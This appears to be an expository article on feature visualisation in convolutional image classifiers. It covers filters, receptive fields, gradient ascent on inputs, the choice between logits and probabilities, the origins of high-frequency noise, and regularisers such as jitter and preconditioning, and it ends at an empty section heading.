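# Feature visualisation in neural networks: gradient ascent on inputs, deconvolution and comparison with the nearest training image

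## What does it mean to visualise a feature?

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for making pictures of what one part of a neural network responds to. Researchers use it mostly on image classifiers, because the inputs are pictures and so people can look at the result. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat the work on artificial networks as the same search for a cell's "preferred stimuli".

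Researchers studying an artificial network have an advantage over Hubel and Wiesel because they can inspect every connection in it. But the connections are easy to interpret only in the first layer.

### Layers, units and activations

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer below. A *unit* is an element of a layer whose response someone wants to study, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image.

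To compute an activation, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. An input with a positive weight raises the activation, and an input with a negative weight lowers it. The sum then usually goes through a nonlinear function. The most common one in the networks discussed here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

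A *feature* is the pattern in an input image that a unit of the network responds to, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a wheel. The word also covers the pattern that corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted mixture of several units.

### Filters, feature maps and class scores

Most published feature visualisations come from convolutional networks, or convnets. According to the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, these remain central to computer vision alongside the newer vision transformers. Their basic part is the *filter*, a small grid of weights that slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. This operation is called convolution.

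*Convolutions for Images*, from Dive into Deep Learning, applies a 2×2 filter to a 3×3 input containing the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order. The filter has 0 and 1 in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row. At the top left position, the filter gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. These four numbers form the *feature map*, the grid of one filter's activations at every position in an image.

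The same chapter has a filter with the obvious purpose of detecting vertical edges. It is one pixel high and two wide, with weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. The result is 0 over flat areas and horizontal edges. With white as 1 and black as 0, a vertical edge gives 1 if it goes from white to black and −1 if it goes from black to white. A ReLU placed after this filter would turn the −1 into 0, leaving a detector for white-to-black edges only.

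The filter has the same weights at every position, so moving the edge two pixels to the right moves the response two pixels to the right. This property is called translation equivariance. In *Convolutions*, Fleuret describes the output as being "translated similarly" to the input.

A convolutional layer has many filters, and each produces its own feature map, also called a channel. "Unit" can mean either a single neuron, which is one cell of a feature map, or the whole channel. The neurons in a channel share their weights, so they respond to the same pattern in different places. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) were made for whole channels.

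A convnet applies *max pooling* between some of its convolutions, keeping only the largest number in each small window of a feature map. This shrinks the map and makes the layers above less sensitive to a pattern's exact position. AlexNet, the convnet that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition challenge, pools over 3×3 windows that move two positions at a time. In the version built in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, the first pooling step reduces each map from 54×54 to 26×26.

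Pooling and stacked convolutions also widen a neuron's *receptive field*, the region of the input image that can affect its activation. Araujo, Norris and Sim derive its size in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). The width starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its window width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes (strides) of all the layers before it. With AlexNet's windows and strides, the field is 11 pixels across in the first convolutional layer, 51 in the second and 163 in the fifth, for an image 224 pixels wide. These figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that the part with real influence has a Gaussian profile and fills only a fraction of the full region.

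The last few layers are usually fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The final layer outputs a score, called a *logit*, for each class. A network that sorts clothing into ten types has ten logits, and AlexNet has a thousand. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a logit as the evidence for a class. A class's probability also depends on the evidence for all the other classes, so it can rise just because the evidence for those classes has fallen.

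### Training images, held-out images and two kinds of gradient

The weights start out random, and training sets them. The network classifies labelled *training images*, a loss function measures how wrong its answers are, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The training set for the 2012 challenge held about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

*Held-out images* come from the same source as the training images, but the training procedure never uses them to adjust the weights. They are needed because a large network can do well on its training images by memorising them. AlexNet has roughly 60 million weights, enough to memorise a small dataset quickly. Its reputation rests on its results on images outside the training set, where the winning entry (seven such networks together) left the correct label out of its top five guesses 15.3% of the time,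 against 26.2% for the best system with hand-designed features.

To find which way to adjust each weight, training computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. We can also hold the weights fixed and compute how fast a unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This is the *gradient with respect to the input*. It has one number for every number in the image, so it has the same shape as the image.

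The two-pixel edge filter illustrates the difference. Its activation is a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights 1 and −1. If the pixels are 0.9 and 0.2, for example, then a = 0.7. The gradient of a with respect to the weights is (0.9, 0.2), which is the pixel values. The gradient with respect to the input is (1, −1), which is the filter, so brightening the left pixel or darkening the right one raises the activation. Training changes the network using gradients of the loss with respect to the weights. Feature visualisation usually leaves the network unchanged and uses gradients with respect to the input to learn about it.

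### Why first-layer filters are already pictures

For a first-layer filter, the input gradient is the filter itself, except where the ReLU sets the output to zero. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, point out that among inputs of a fixed overall magnitude, the one that most excites a first-layer unit is proportional to its filter. This is because a weighted sum of pixels is largest when the pixel vector points in the same direction as the weight vector. Displaying the weights as a small image is therefore enough to show the pattern that most strongly activates the unit.

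In Fleuret's lecture *Looking at parameters*, each of AlexNet's first-layer filters is an 11×11 grid with three weights at every position, one each for red, green and blue, which is the format of a tiny colour photograph. Some weights are negative, so they have to be rescaled for display, for instance by drawing the lowest as black and the highest as white. The filters then appear as striped patches at various angles and as blobs of contrasting colour. One of Fleuret's examples responds to a round green spot on red.

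Such pictures have been useful in practice. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) looked at their first-layer filters during training and saw that a few dominated the rest, so they capped the size of the weights in each filter.

Even here, it helps to see a filter's output. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* trains a small convnet on pictures of clothing. It describes a 5×5 filter as hard to interpret in isolation and prints the feature maps next to it. Some maps reproduce the filled silhouette of a shoe or shirt. Others are bright along the item's left or right boundary, and their filters have bright columns beside dark ones, much like the (1, −1) edge filter.

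### Why deeper filters are not

In the version of AlexNet that Fleuret displays, a second-layer filter is a 5×5 grid with 64 weights at each position, one for each first-layer channel. A pixel has only three colour values, so it cannot show all 64 weights. Fleuret prints some of the channels as separate grey tiles and finds it difficult to tell from them what the units do.

Second-layer weights are hard to interpret partly because there are so many channels, but mainly because each weight multiplies an activation, and the weight is meaningless to a viewer who doesn't know what that activation represents. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has to work out what each stored value represents before the instructions make sense. First-layer weights don't require this work because their inputs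 are the red, green and blue channels of the image.

Multiplying the weights of successive layers together would translate a deeper filter back into pixels if every layer were linear, since a chain of linear steps is equal to a single one. This fails in networks with ReLUs because they are nonlinear. Suppose one first-layer unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and a second-layer unit adds their outputs. The second-layer unit responds to any difference between the two pixels, whichever is brighter. But if one ignores the ReLUs and adds the two filters, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) cancel to (0, 0), and the resulting picture is blank even though the unit is a good edge detector.

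The same problem occurs in real networks. Voss and colleagues describe units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detect boundaries between fine and coarse textures, with the fine texture on either side. When they multiplied the weights through and skipped the nonlinearities, the two cases cancelled out, and fine texture seemed to have no effect on the units, when it actually excited or inhibited them depending on the context. Multiplied-out weights are still a useful rough guide in other cases, and Voss and colleagues use them often, but they don't reliably show what a deep unit responds to, as a printed filter does for a shallow one.

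### Looking at a deeper unit

The weights of a deeper unit do not form a picture, so researchers use three main methods to study how the unit responds to images.

The simplest way to visualise a feature is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most strongly, its *top-activating images*. These are real photographs, which is reassuring, but they contain more than one thing. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a bird on a branch, where the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch matters. The collection may also lack the most informative images.

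One can build an image from scratch instead of searching for one, usually by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction of the input gradient. Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, called activation maximisation, in 2009. One can also start with a real photograph and work backwards, layer by layer, from the unit's response to a picture of the parts of the photograph that produced it. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet.

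The textbook chapter *Learned Features* says that people cannot interpret many of the images that activation maximisation produces. It also warns that clear images can create an illusion of understanding. Someone who sees that a unit responds to daisies may feel they understand the network, even though its units interact in complicated ways and many don't match any concept people have a name for.

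A feature visualisation may not show what the unit responds to in ordinary use. An image built to push an activation as high as possible may look unlike any photograph the network normally handles, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that unconstrained optimisation tends to excite units in ways that do not occur in real life.

The other question is whether the feature is general or belongs to a few particular training images. Visualisation may produce much the same clear picture of a daisy for a unit that responds to daisies of all kinds as for an overspecialised one that responds to a single daisy photograph in the training set and its near-copies. Held-out daisy photographs can help distinguish the two units, because the general one should respond strongly to many of them and the overspecialised one only weakly.

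## How does gradient ascent on the input make a picture of a feature?

Erhan and colleagues wanted a picture of what a unit computes at any depth in a network. They assumed that the input a unit responds to most strongly gives a good first impression of what the unit does. One can search existing images for that input, but one then has to decide how many of the top-activating images to keep and work out what they have in common.

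They saw no need to search only existing images when they could look among all possible images for the one that produces the highest activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also favour optimisation because it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. In the earlier example of the bird on a branch, gradient ascent would add a branch only if the branch raised the activation.

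### The problem and the procedure

Erhan and colleagues wrote the problem as:

x* = argmax hᵢⱼ(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and θ is the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed. The function hᵢⱼ gives the activation of unit i in layer j. "Argmax" means the input at which a function is largest, so x* is an image. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. It measures the image's overall magnitude, which the researcher fixes at ρ.

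Without a fixed norm there may be no best image, because scaling up every pixel can keep raising the activation. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, had already posed the same problem for a simpler kind of unit, using an idea from neurophysiology. They usually set the norm to the average norm of their input images, to make the result comparable to a typical input, and Erhan and colleagues did the same.

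The activation hᵢⱼ in this formula is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before the nonlinear function. The networks used sigmoid units, which map this sum to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid always rises with the sum, so the same image maximises both. But the sigmoid is almost flat when the sum is far from zero, so its gradient there would be too small to be of much use.

The procedure has five steps:

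1. Start from a random image, drawing each pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the input.
3. Move the image a small distance along the gradient: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂hᵢⱼ/∂xₜ, where ε is the step size.
4. Rescale the new image so that its norm is ρ again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly increases any more.

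The same step size worked best for all the units in a layer. The procedure does not keep pixels within the range of a real image, so an optimised image can contain negative values, which the published pictures show as black, with zero as grey. When Erhan and colleagues kept the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1, the results were worse. Later researchers often stop after a set number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps for every image.

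### A linear unit

Suppose a unit has two input pixels, weights w = (3, 4), no bias and no nonlinear function, so its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. With ρ = 1, the possible images are the points on a circle of radius 1.

The activation is ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos α, where α is the angle between the filter's weights w and the image x. Since ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5 and ‖x‖ = 1, this is 5 cos α, which is largest when the image points in the same direction as the weights. The best image is therefore the filter divided by its length, (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8), and its activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

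Gradient ascent finds the same answer. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), which has an activation of 3, a step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling to a norm of 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next three steps raise the activation to 4.56, 4.80 and 4.91, and it keeps approaching 5. Without the rescaling, every step would add 2.5 to the activation and the search would never end.

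### What nonlinear layers change

In a deeper unit the gradient depends on the current image, so it has to be recomputed at every step. Erhan and colleagues work this out for a second-layer unit above a layer of sigmoids. If first-layer unit k has filter wₖ and output sₖ, and its connection to the second-layer unit has weight vₖ, then the gradient is:

∂h/∂x = Σₖ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ

Each step therefore adds a mixture of first-layer filters to the image. A filter's share depends on the connection vₖ and on the factor sₖ(1 − sₖ), which is 0.25 when the first-layer unit is halfway between off and on and close to zero when it is fully off or fully on. As the image changes, some filters drop out and others enter. For deeper units, backpropagation (the algorithm that computes gradients in training) repeats this calculation layer by layer, down to the pixels.

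A nonlinear unit can also have more than one best image. The second-layer edge detector from the previous section, which adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has two when the norm is 1. They are roughly (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both give an activation of 1.41. Gradient ascent reaches the first if the left pixel starts brighter and the second if the right one does. In general it finds only a local maximum, an image whose activation no small change can increase. If different starts lead to different maxima, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation or displaying them all.

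The choice of ρ, the norm of the image, matters more for a nonlinear unit than for a linear one, where it affects only the contrast of the picture. The units that Berkes and Wiskott studied had a linear term plus a quadratic term, which depends on products of pairs of pixels. When the norm is small, the linear term dominates and the best image looks like the linear filter. When it is large, the quadratic term dominates and the best image can look completely different.

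### The 2009 experiments

Erhan and colleagues tested the method on deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, both trained without labels. In a deep belief net, each layer learns a probability model of the layer below, so the network can generate images. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore its input from a corrupted copy. Erhan and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, made by warping digits from the standard MNIST dataset, and on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12×12 pixels.

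The optimised images became more complex from layer to layer. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes that looked like incomplete or invented digits. On natural patches, the second layer of the deep belief net produced striped gratings, and the upper layers of the autoencoder produced corners among other patterns. The deep belief net's first-layer filters for natural patches lacked the clean local edges that researchers expect. Someone who saw only those filters might have dismissed the network, but its second-layer images included edge-like patterns.

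For each unit, they ran gradient ascent from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most of the nine runs produced roughly the same pattern and reached similar activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the activation functions of these units came close to having a single peak. The evidence for a single peak is limited, because they judged the patterns' similarity by eye and nine starts from uniform noise could all miss a peak that is hard to reach from there.

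They also checked whether the patterns were specific to their units, because one can learn little about a unit from a pattern that excites every unit. They fed each optimised image back into the network and recorded the activations of both the target unit and the others, correcting for units that are active for almost any input. Each image mostly excited the unit it was made for.

### Comparison with sampling and weighted sums

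Erhan and colleagues compared the optimised images with two other kinds of picture. They made the first kind by sampling, which requires a network that can generate images, so they used the deep belief net. They fixed ("clamped") one unit at 1, randomly sampled compatible values for the other units, and passed the result down to the pixels. Repeating this gives many images typical of those the network generates when the unit is on, which one can view separately or average.

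On natural patches, each unit's samples all showed about the same pattern. On digits, each unit had one or two kinds of sample, and the average looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other. The optimised images looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, because a sampled digit also reflects all the other units that were active when the network produced it. With sampling, the viewer has to find the feature that whole examples share, while activation maximisation gives something closer to the feature but leaves the viewer to work out which examples contain it.

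Under one condition the two methods agree. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the unit is on, given an image x, is:

p(on | x) = p(x | on) × p(on) / p(x)

If nearly all the samples with the unit on are the same image, p(x | on) is close to zero for every other image. The repeated image is then both the average sample and the one that maximises the activation. When more varied images turn a unit on, there is less reason to expect the average sample to match the maximising image.

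The other comparison method came from Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*. They drew each second-layer unit as a sum of first-layer filters, each multiplied by the weight of its connection to the unit. In their network, trained on 14×14 patches of natural images, most second-layer weights were close to zero, so a handful of edge filters made up most of each picture. The edges combined into longer contours, corners and junctions.

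Erhan and colleagues applied this method to their own deep belief net with 100 filters per unit, a number they chose by eye. On digits, the sums seemed to contain only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found, and the optimised patterns were sharper. The gradient formula above helps explain why. If all the first-layer units are equally sensitive, the gradient points along the weighted sum. The sum is then roughly the first step of gradient ascent, while the full procedure continues and accounts for the nonlinearities as the image changes. All these comparisons were visual because there was no objective measure of which picture was best.

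### From small patches to photographs

The method failed when Erhan and colleagues tried natural image patches of 20×20 pixels. Gradient ascent from different starting points no longer converged on a single best image. Sampling also failed, because the samples for one unit were of many different kinds and their average was uninterpretable. Erhan and colleagues thought this was because the larger patches were more complex, and that the method might have worked on digits and 12×12 patches only because those are simple. They expected better results with convolutional networks.

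Within three years a similar optimisation had produced a recognisable picture from a network trained on much larger images. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder with a billion connections on 200×200 frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then used 37,000 labelled test images to look for a unit that could tell faces from other objects. The best one was right 81.7% of the time, against 64.8% for always answering "no face". When they maximised that unit's activation with the input's norm fixed at 1, the optimised image was a face, and so were the images that activated the unit most. This result is compatible with the 20×20 failure, because a carefully chosen unit with one recognisable optimum may also have others. Le and colleagues warn that the optimisation can get stuck at a local optimum.

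Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convnet trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Each output unit corresponds to a known class, which makes it easy to choose a unit. The paper replaces the fixed norm with a penalty and maximises S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where I is the image, S_c is the logit of class c and λ sets the penalty's strength. For the linear unit above, the best image under this penalty is w/(2λ), which is again the filter rescaled. With λ = 2.5, it is exactly (0.6, 0.8).

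"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" started from an all-zero image, which represented the average training photograph for its network, and added that average back at the end. The resulting images showed recognisable parts of the class, often with several views of it in one image. On deep convnets, gradient ascent alone tends to produce noise, and most later methods add stronger regularisers.

### Choosing what to maximise

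The procedure works for any number that the network computes from the image, provided the gradient exists. *Feature Visualization* lists several options for an image classifier, of which four are in common use:

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the optimised image is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One cell of a feature map, A(u, v) | The pattern that excites the filter at one position |
| Channel | The sum or average of A(u, v) over all positions | The pattern that excites the filter anywhere in the frame |
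| Class logit | S_c, the score before softmax | The evidence for class c |
| Class probability | p_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ) | An input that the network assigns to class c over all others |

For a single neuron, the gradient is zero outside the receptive field, so plain gradient ascent leaves the rest of the image unchanged. With the channel objective, every position contributes to the gradient, and the optimised image often repeats one pattern across the frame.

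A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one, at every layer, by a list of numbers called a token, so it has no feature maps in the sense that a convnet does. Zhu and Cangelosi treated one fixed entry of this list as a channel and combined its values across all the tokens. They obtained recognisable images of ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples from the class logits of three convnets and a transformer, though the transformer's images were more diffuse and had less distinct outlines.

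The objective can be a direction in a layer's activations instead of a unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, studied one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating network. They compared the layer's raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One raw channel produced a mixture of eyes, paws, fur and feathers, while one sparse feature produced human figures from several random starts. They judged the pictures by eye and showed only a few in detail, but the contrast suggests that an unclear picture may come from a poor choice of objective as well as from poor optimisation.

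Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images to maximise the activity that a model predicts for regions of the human brain. For a region known to respond to faces, the images had face-like features, and the predicted response was about four times as strong as for a photograph of a face. An optimised image can therefore be recognisable and still produce a much stronger response than an ordinary example.

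### Why logits rather than probabilities?

Simonyan and colleagues found that maximising a class's probability, the classifier's final output, gave less distinct images than maximising its logit. They explained that gradient ascent can raise the probability of one class by lowering the logits of the others. For example, if three classes each have a logit of 2, each has a probability of one third. Lowering the other two logits to −2 raises the first class's probability to 96%, although the evidence for that class has not changed. An image optimised in this way may show the absence of other classes more than the presence of the intended one.

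*Feature Visualization* also reports better images from logits, but mentions another possible reason, which is that softmax makes the optimisation harder. The gradient of the probability, which Nguyen and colleagues give in their survey, shows how this could happen:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂S_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂x)

The factor p_c in front is tiny at the start, about 0.001 in a network with a thousand classes and roughly equal logits, so the first steps are very small unless a larger step size makes up for it. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor and leaves the part in brackets unchanged.

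The logarithm therefore helps to tell the two explanations apart. The part in brackets still rewards lowering the other logits, so the logarithm should help if the small factor is the problem, but not if this reward is. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried a version of this in *Feature Visualization* and found it no better than the plain probability. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues found that the logarithm worked well and recommended it. However, they were optimising through a trained image generator, and according to *Feature Visualization*, a strong learned prior of that kind makes probabilities workable anyway.

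Experiments on three-dimensional shapes also favour the logarithm of the probability. *DAM* (2024) applies activation maximisation to classifiers of 3D point clouds. Maximising logits produced shapes with many stray points, and maximising plain probabilities produced malformed ones. On a score for how representative and varied the shapes are, which has a minimum of 1, the logarithm reached 1.78 and the plain probability 1.13. The preference for logits may therefore not carry over from photographs to other kinds of input.

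Logits also have a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image with a high logit for one class may have an even higher logit for a similar one. An image optimised for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, because the animals look alike. The probability and its logarithm both penalise this overlap, so they are better for finding what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala, while the logit is better for finding all the evidence for a hartebeest, including features the two animals share.

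## Why does plain gradient ascent give noise, and what do the remedies add?

Activation maximisation gave clear patterns on handwritten digits and small patches with a fixed norm as the only constraint. On a large convnet trained on photographs, the same procedure usually produces noise. In a typical case, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person wouldn't recognise one in it.

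The noise consists mostly of high frequencies, which are changes in brightness or colour from one pixel to the next. Low frequencies are gradual changes over a large area, like a sky that grows paler towards the horizon. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise. Long runs usually bring out some of the pattern the unit detects, but the noise dominates it.

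### Where the noise comes from

Training adjusts the weights using only photographs, so it does little to control how the network responds to anything else. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, describe such networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they learned from. Photographs are a tiny fraction of possible pixel grids, and gradient ascent soon moves the input away from them.

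Small changes to many pixels can also add up to a large change in activation. A colour image of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear unit's weights all have magnitude 0.01. Raising each number by 0.01 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, increases the activation by about 15. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) cites this nearly linear behaviour as a reason why so many unnatural images produce extreme activations.

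This explains why unnatural images can excite a unit, but not why they contain so much fine detail. According to *Feature Visualization*, an important cause is that strided convolutions and pooling create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row of seven has windows covering pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 lie in two windows and the rest in one, so if the filter's weights and the gradient at every output are all 1, the gradients at the pixels are 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1.

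In two dimensions the same unevenness produces a checkerboard. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, so away from the borders some pixels lie in nine windows and others in four. Max pooling makes the gradient even more uneven, because only the largest activation in each window receives any. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes a similar checkerboard in pictures made by image-generating networks.

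Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the noise may also come from large weights on high-frequency filters. In AlexNet-like networks, they found that the five lowest-frequency edge filters in the first layer had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may therefore need larger weights on the high-frequency filters. These weights also multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels, which would favour fine detail. They call this explanation tentative, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also say that they do not fully understand the noise.

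### The link to adversarial examples

Gradient ascent can also start from a real photograph. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a network labels a school bus "ostrich" after a slight change to the pixels. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and call the unrecognisable images that start from noise "rubbish" or "fooling" examples. Both result from following the input gradient without requiring the image to look natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, point out that the high-frequency patterns are less common in networks that resist adversarial changes, which supports a link between these patterns and adversarial examples.

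The noise therefore reveals a real weakness in the network, which matters for security, but it is little help in learning what the unit responds to in photographs.

### Penalties and blurring

The simplest remedies subtract a penalty R(x) from the activation, so that the problem becomes:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the penalty as an assumption about which images are probable. Each update then combines a step that raises the activation with a step towards a more probable image. Using no penalty means assuming that every image, including pure static, is equally probable.

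Simonyan and colleagues used an L2 penalty, λ‖x‖², which corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on the average photograph. It discourages extreme pixel values but ignores how the pixels are arranged. For example, the rows (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have a squared norm of 4, so a single edge and a fine stripe receive the same penalty.

Total variation compares neighbouring pixels instead. The absolute differences between neighbours add up to 2 in the first row and 6 in the second, so the stripe costs three times as much. With both penalties, the objective is:

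x* = argmax [a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂ Σ ((x(u+1, v) − x(u, v))² + (x(u, v+1) − x(u, v))²)^(β/2)]

Here u and v give a pixel's column and row, and the sum runs over all pixels and colour channels. Setting β = 1 gives the standard total variation. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph from a network's activations, this setting left isolated spikes in the result. Setting β to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but made the result blurrier. Total variation favours smooth images, so it suppresses real edges and fine textures along with the noise.

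Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r that they applied to the image after each gradient step of size η:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

This form is more general, because r does not have to be the gradient of any penalty. One of their operations was a Gaussian blur applied every few steps. Blurring has the same effect as an L2 penalty that grows with frequency, so it also removes real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it smooths an image while preserving its edges.

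The gradient is rarely exactly zero at any pixel, so every part of the image drifts towards some pattern, even where it adds almost nothing to the activation. Yosinski and colleagues therefore used two more operations to clear the background. One set pixels to zero if their values were small, and the other did so if they contributed little to the activation. They estimated a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value in each colour channel by the gradient and adding up the results.

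They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. The one they liked best used very weak L2 decay and a blur every four steps, with no pixel clipping. The optimisation failed when the L2 decay was too strong. They reported that a viewer could nearly always guess a class from a set of these pictures. But they had chosen both the settings and the displayed pictures for ease of interpretation, so the pictures' clarity is weaker evidence about the units.

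### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Researchers can also require that an image keep exciting the unit after a small random change. In the case of shifts, called jitter, the quantity to maximise is the average activation over all the shifts τ in some range:

x* = argmax E_τ[a(shift(x, τ))]

Computing the average over all shifts would be slow, so the procedure draws one new shift at each step. This assumes that a real feature survives a small shift of the image, while noise depends on the exact alignment of pixels.

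An example shows why this works. Suppose a unit at a fixed position has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). An image with the same values gives an activation of 4, but shifting the image by one pixel, with the last value wrapping around to the front, gives −4, so the average is 0. If the weights and image instead share the broader pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the activation is 8 before the shift and 4 after it, so the average is 6.

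Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures in an image for AlexNet's "tree frog" class. They explain that jitter counteracts the heavy downsampling in the early layers because it makes successive gradients fall on different pixels. However, jitter of a few pixels does not stop a pattern from repeating across the frame.

### Optimising in a different basis

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. Gradient ascent can change these amounts instead of the pixels, converting them back into an image at every step. In photographs, low frequencies carry much more energy than high ones. *Feature Visualization* rescales the frequencies so that all have equal energy, which makes the low frequencies change faster during optimisation. The red, green and blue values of a photograph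 also tend to rise and fall together, so the method measures their correlations in the training set and uses uncorrelated colour coordinates.

To see how rescaling changes the path, suppose an image has a low-frequency component with amplitude l and a high-frequency component with amplitude h, and that the gradient is 1 for both. A step of plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 changes each by 0.1. If we write l as 4z and optimise z instead of l, the gradient with respect to z is 4. The same step then changes z by 0.4 and l by 1.6, which is 16 times the change in h.

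The peaks stay where they were, because the gradient with respect to l is zero at a peak and remains zero when multiplied by four. Every image also remains available, because each value of l corresponds to a value of z. But if there are several peaks, the new path may lead to a different one. Unlike a penalty, this kind of change, called *preconditioning*, does not alter the score of any image.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Their images kept improving when they greatly increased the number of steps, so the search had not reached a peak. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser turned off. Both results could be explained by the runs stopping before the high frequencies had time to grow.

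### The 2017 recipe

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from a combination of this basis with random transformations. The recipe takes 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. Before computing the activation at each step, it transforms the image as follows:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
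2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

The recipe uses the transformations to make noise ineffective and the basis to make it slow to appear, with no separate penalty for noise.

### Generator networks as learned priors

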